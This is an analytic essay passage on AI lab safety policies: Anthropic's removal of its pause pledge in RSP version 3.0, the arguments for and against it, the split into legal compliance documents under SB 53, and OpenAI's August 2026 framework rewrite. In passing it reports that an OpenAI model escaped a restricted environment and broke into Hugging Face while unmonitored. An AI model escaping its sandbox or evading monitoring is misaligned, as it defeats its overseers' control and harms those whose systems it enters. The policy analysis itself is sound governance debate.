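A larger survey would fix that problem, but not the more serious problem that everyone surveyed works for the company that wants to release the model.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3 but thought the company's system for reaching such conclusions had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

When biology tests could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic treated the model as if it had, as version 2.2 required. The tests were again inconclusive for Opus 4.6, but this time Anthropic accepted its employees' opinions as enough to rule it out. The pressure Karnofsky describes would tend to produce decisions like this.

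However, crossing this threshold would have required little extra work. It called for ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risk from models pursuing their own aims. Anthropic had done much of that work for its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, published on 10 February. The pressure Karnofsky describes came from the higher thresholds. If Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 crossed the lower threshold, it would still have had to show that the model was well short of the next one, which could have required a pause.

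The survey doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, and Opus 4.6 may well have been unable to replace a junior researcher. Version 3.0 dropped this threshold about three weeks after the model's release, when Anthropic's tests could no longer show whether a model was below it. Anthropic kept the requirement for a case about misaligned models but attached it to a new sabotage threshold.

### A broken promise or a corrected mistake

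In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi treats the rewrite as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter under Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast, and that outsiders should hold it to the thresholds. The commenter argued that if Anthropic could change the policy whenever it wanted, it had never committed to pausing. Another critic had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the promise to pause, on which some people had based career decisions.

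Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom the first commenter had quoted, replied that the old text did make clear when the company would pause. He said he had not been addressing whether Anthropic might later change the text. Karnofsky pointed out that the RSP had always allowed revisions, and said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a firm commitment to pause.

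Karnofsky first defends the change by arguing that Anthropic had set its targets badly, asking what would make the risk low without checking whether a company could do it. He contrasts the higher thresholds with Anthropic's ASL-3 defences against jailbreaks, which were a difficult but achievable target. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant without something like the RSP, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. The first commenter doubts that this protects the public much, and estimates that about ten hours of effort will still jailbreak nearly any model.

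That commenter agrees with Karnofsky that the highest security targets were unachievable, and had told Anthropic employees so for years. The commenter says the employees dismissed the warning. This weakens the first defence. Anthropic may have been right to drop an impossible promise, but it had benefited from that promise for more than two years, and at least one outsider had warned that it could not be kept.

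Karnofsky's second defence is that a pause by one company achieves little. He expects some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and thinks a company that stopped and raised the alarm in the political climate of early 2026 would have looked deluded. He also argues that a truce is most credible when the leader in a race proposes it, and that a company that pauses may lose the lead. The official announcement adds that after testing, a company often can't show that a model's risk is either low or high. In this "zone of ambiguity", it would have only a weak case for asking others to stop.

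A critic replied that political will depends partly on what AI companies tell the public, and that Anthropic should have been calling loudly for a general pause. That autumn, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit independent evaluators, which gives the critic's argument some support. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller commitment than pausing, so this is only modest evidence that one company's restraint can influence another.

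Karnofsky also wrote that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. Events in the following months mostly support his view. Anthropic chose its six-week delay after dropping the duty to pause, and OpenAI's September pause followed a model's escape from a restricted environment. The best counterexample is OpenAI's decision in August to stop the Astra work that did not meet its new controls, which it linked to the Critical threshold.

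If Karnofsky's prediction was right, the old pledge would have failed when Anthropic most needed it, and dropping it made the policy more honest. Dropping it also reduced public pressure on Anthropic, because a company that breaks a clear promise has more to explain than one that never made it. Version 3.0 keeps part of that pressure. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies continuing partly by what its competitors are doing, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

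### Separate documents for the law

Version 3.0 also limits the RSP to the catastrophic risks that Anthropic considers most important. Anthropic addresses additional or different legal requirements in other documents, mainly its Frontier Compliance Framework. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the RSP in its plain sense, such as a threat to human existence, and leaves the dollar and casualty figures in laws such as SB 53 to its compliance documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves a similar purpose to Anthropic's compliance framework but is based on the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI's voluntary and legal texts are more closely connected.

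Separating the compliance document from the voluntary policy affects how easily a company can rewrite its promises. If only the compliance document counts as the published framework that SB 53 enforces, a company can promise more in its voluntary policy without risking a fine, and can drop those promises without changing its legal duties. If one document serves both purposes, the company has a reason to remove any promise it might fail to keep. Courts have not yet decided whether a voluntary policy could count as part of the enforceable framework.

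Anthropic probably didn't drop its pledge to pause mainly to avoid legal liability under SB 53. It dropped the pledge about eight weeks after the law took effect, but Karnofsky had begun arguing for the change in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law. The law may still have affected when Anthropic finished the rewrite or how it divided the material between documents.

### The revision OpenAI announced in August 2026

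OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, the company said most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

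Apart from the section on Critical safeguards that OpenAI published on 1 September, no revised framework has appeared, as far as public reporting shows.

Karnofsky had argued that companies should revise their policies before reaching a threshold that would force a change, because a last-minute revision suggests that they will discard any rule that becomes inconvenient. OpenAI announced its revision when it already suspected that Astra had reached the threshold. That timing looks bad, but the changes it has disclosed so far mostly add protection, such as mandatory monitoring during reinforcement learning of its most capable models. It isn't yet clear whether the revision as a whole will be stricter or looser. That will depend largely on whether OpenAI keeps the duty to halt development at Critical and all four conditions on lowering its safeguards in response to a competitor.

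### Whether a costly rewrite shows that the old rule was binding

Companies rarely spend a year removing a rule that doesn't affect them. Karnofsky says the old RSP was distorting Anthropic's work on safeguards and risk assessment every day, so it was clearly having some effect. By contrast, OpenAI's removal of the low and medium levels is almost no evidence of whether its framework was binding, because no decision depended on those levels.

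Even when a rewrite has real downsides for the company, it is only moderate evidence that the old rule would have changed upcoming decisions. A company may also rewrite a rule it would have ignored anyway, to avoid the embarrassment of openly breaking it or to reduce its legal exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that companies make such rewrites in 60% of cases where the old rule would have changed decisions and in 30% of cases where it would not. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so seeing such a rewrite would raise a reader's probability that the rule would have mattered from 50% to 67%.

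Even that conclusion concerns decisions that Anthropic never had to make. The pledge to pause is not known to have stopped any launch or training run while it was in force. The rewrite suggests that Anthropic expected the pledge to become a heavy burden, and it shows that the company was unwilling to bear it. The pledge may have influenced how Anthropic planned its security work and assessed its models until February 2026, but it could not constrain any launch after that. There would be much better evidence that the pledge was binding if Anthropic had delayed a model under the old rule while the rewrite was still under discussion, but no such delay is publicly known.
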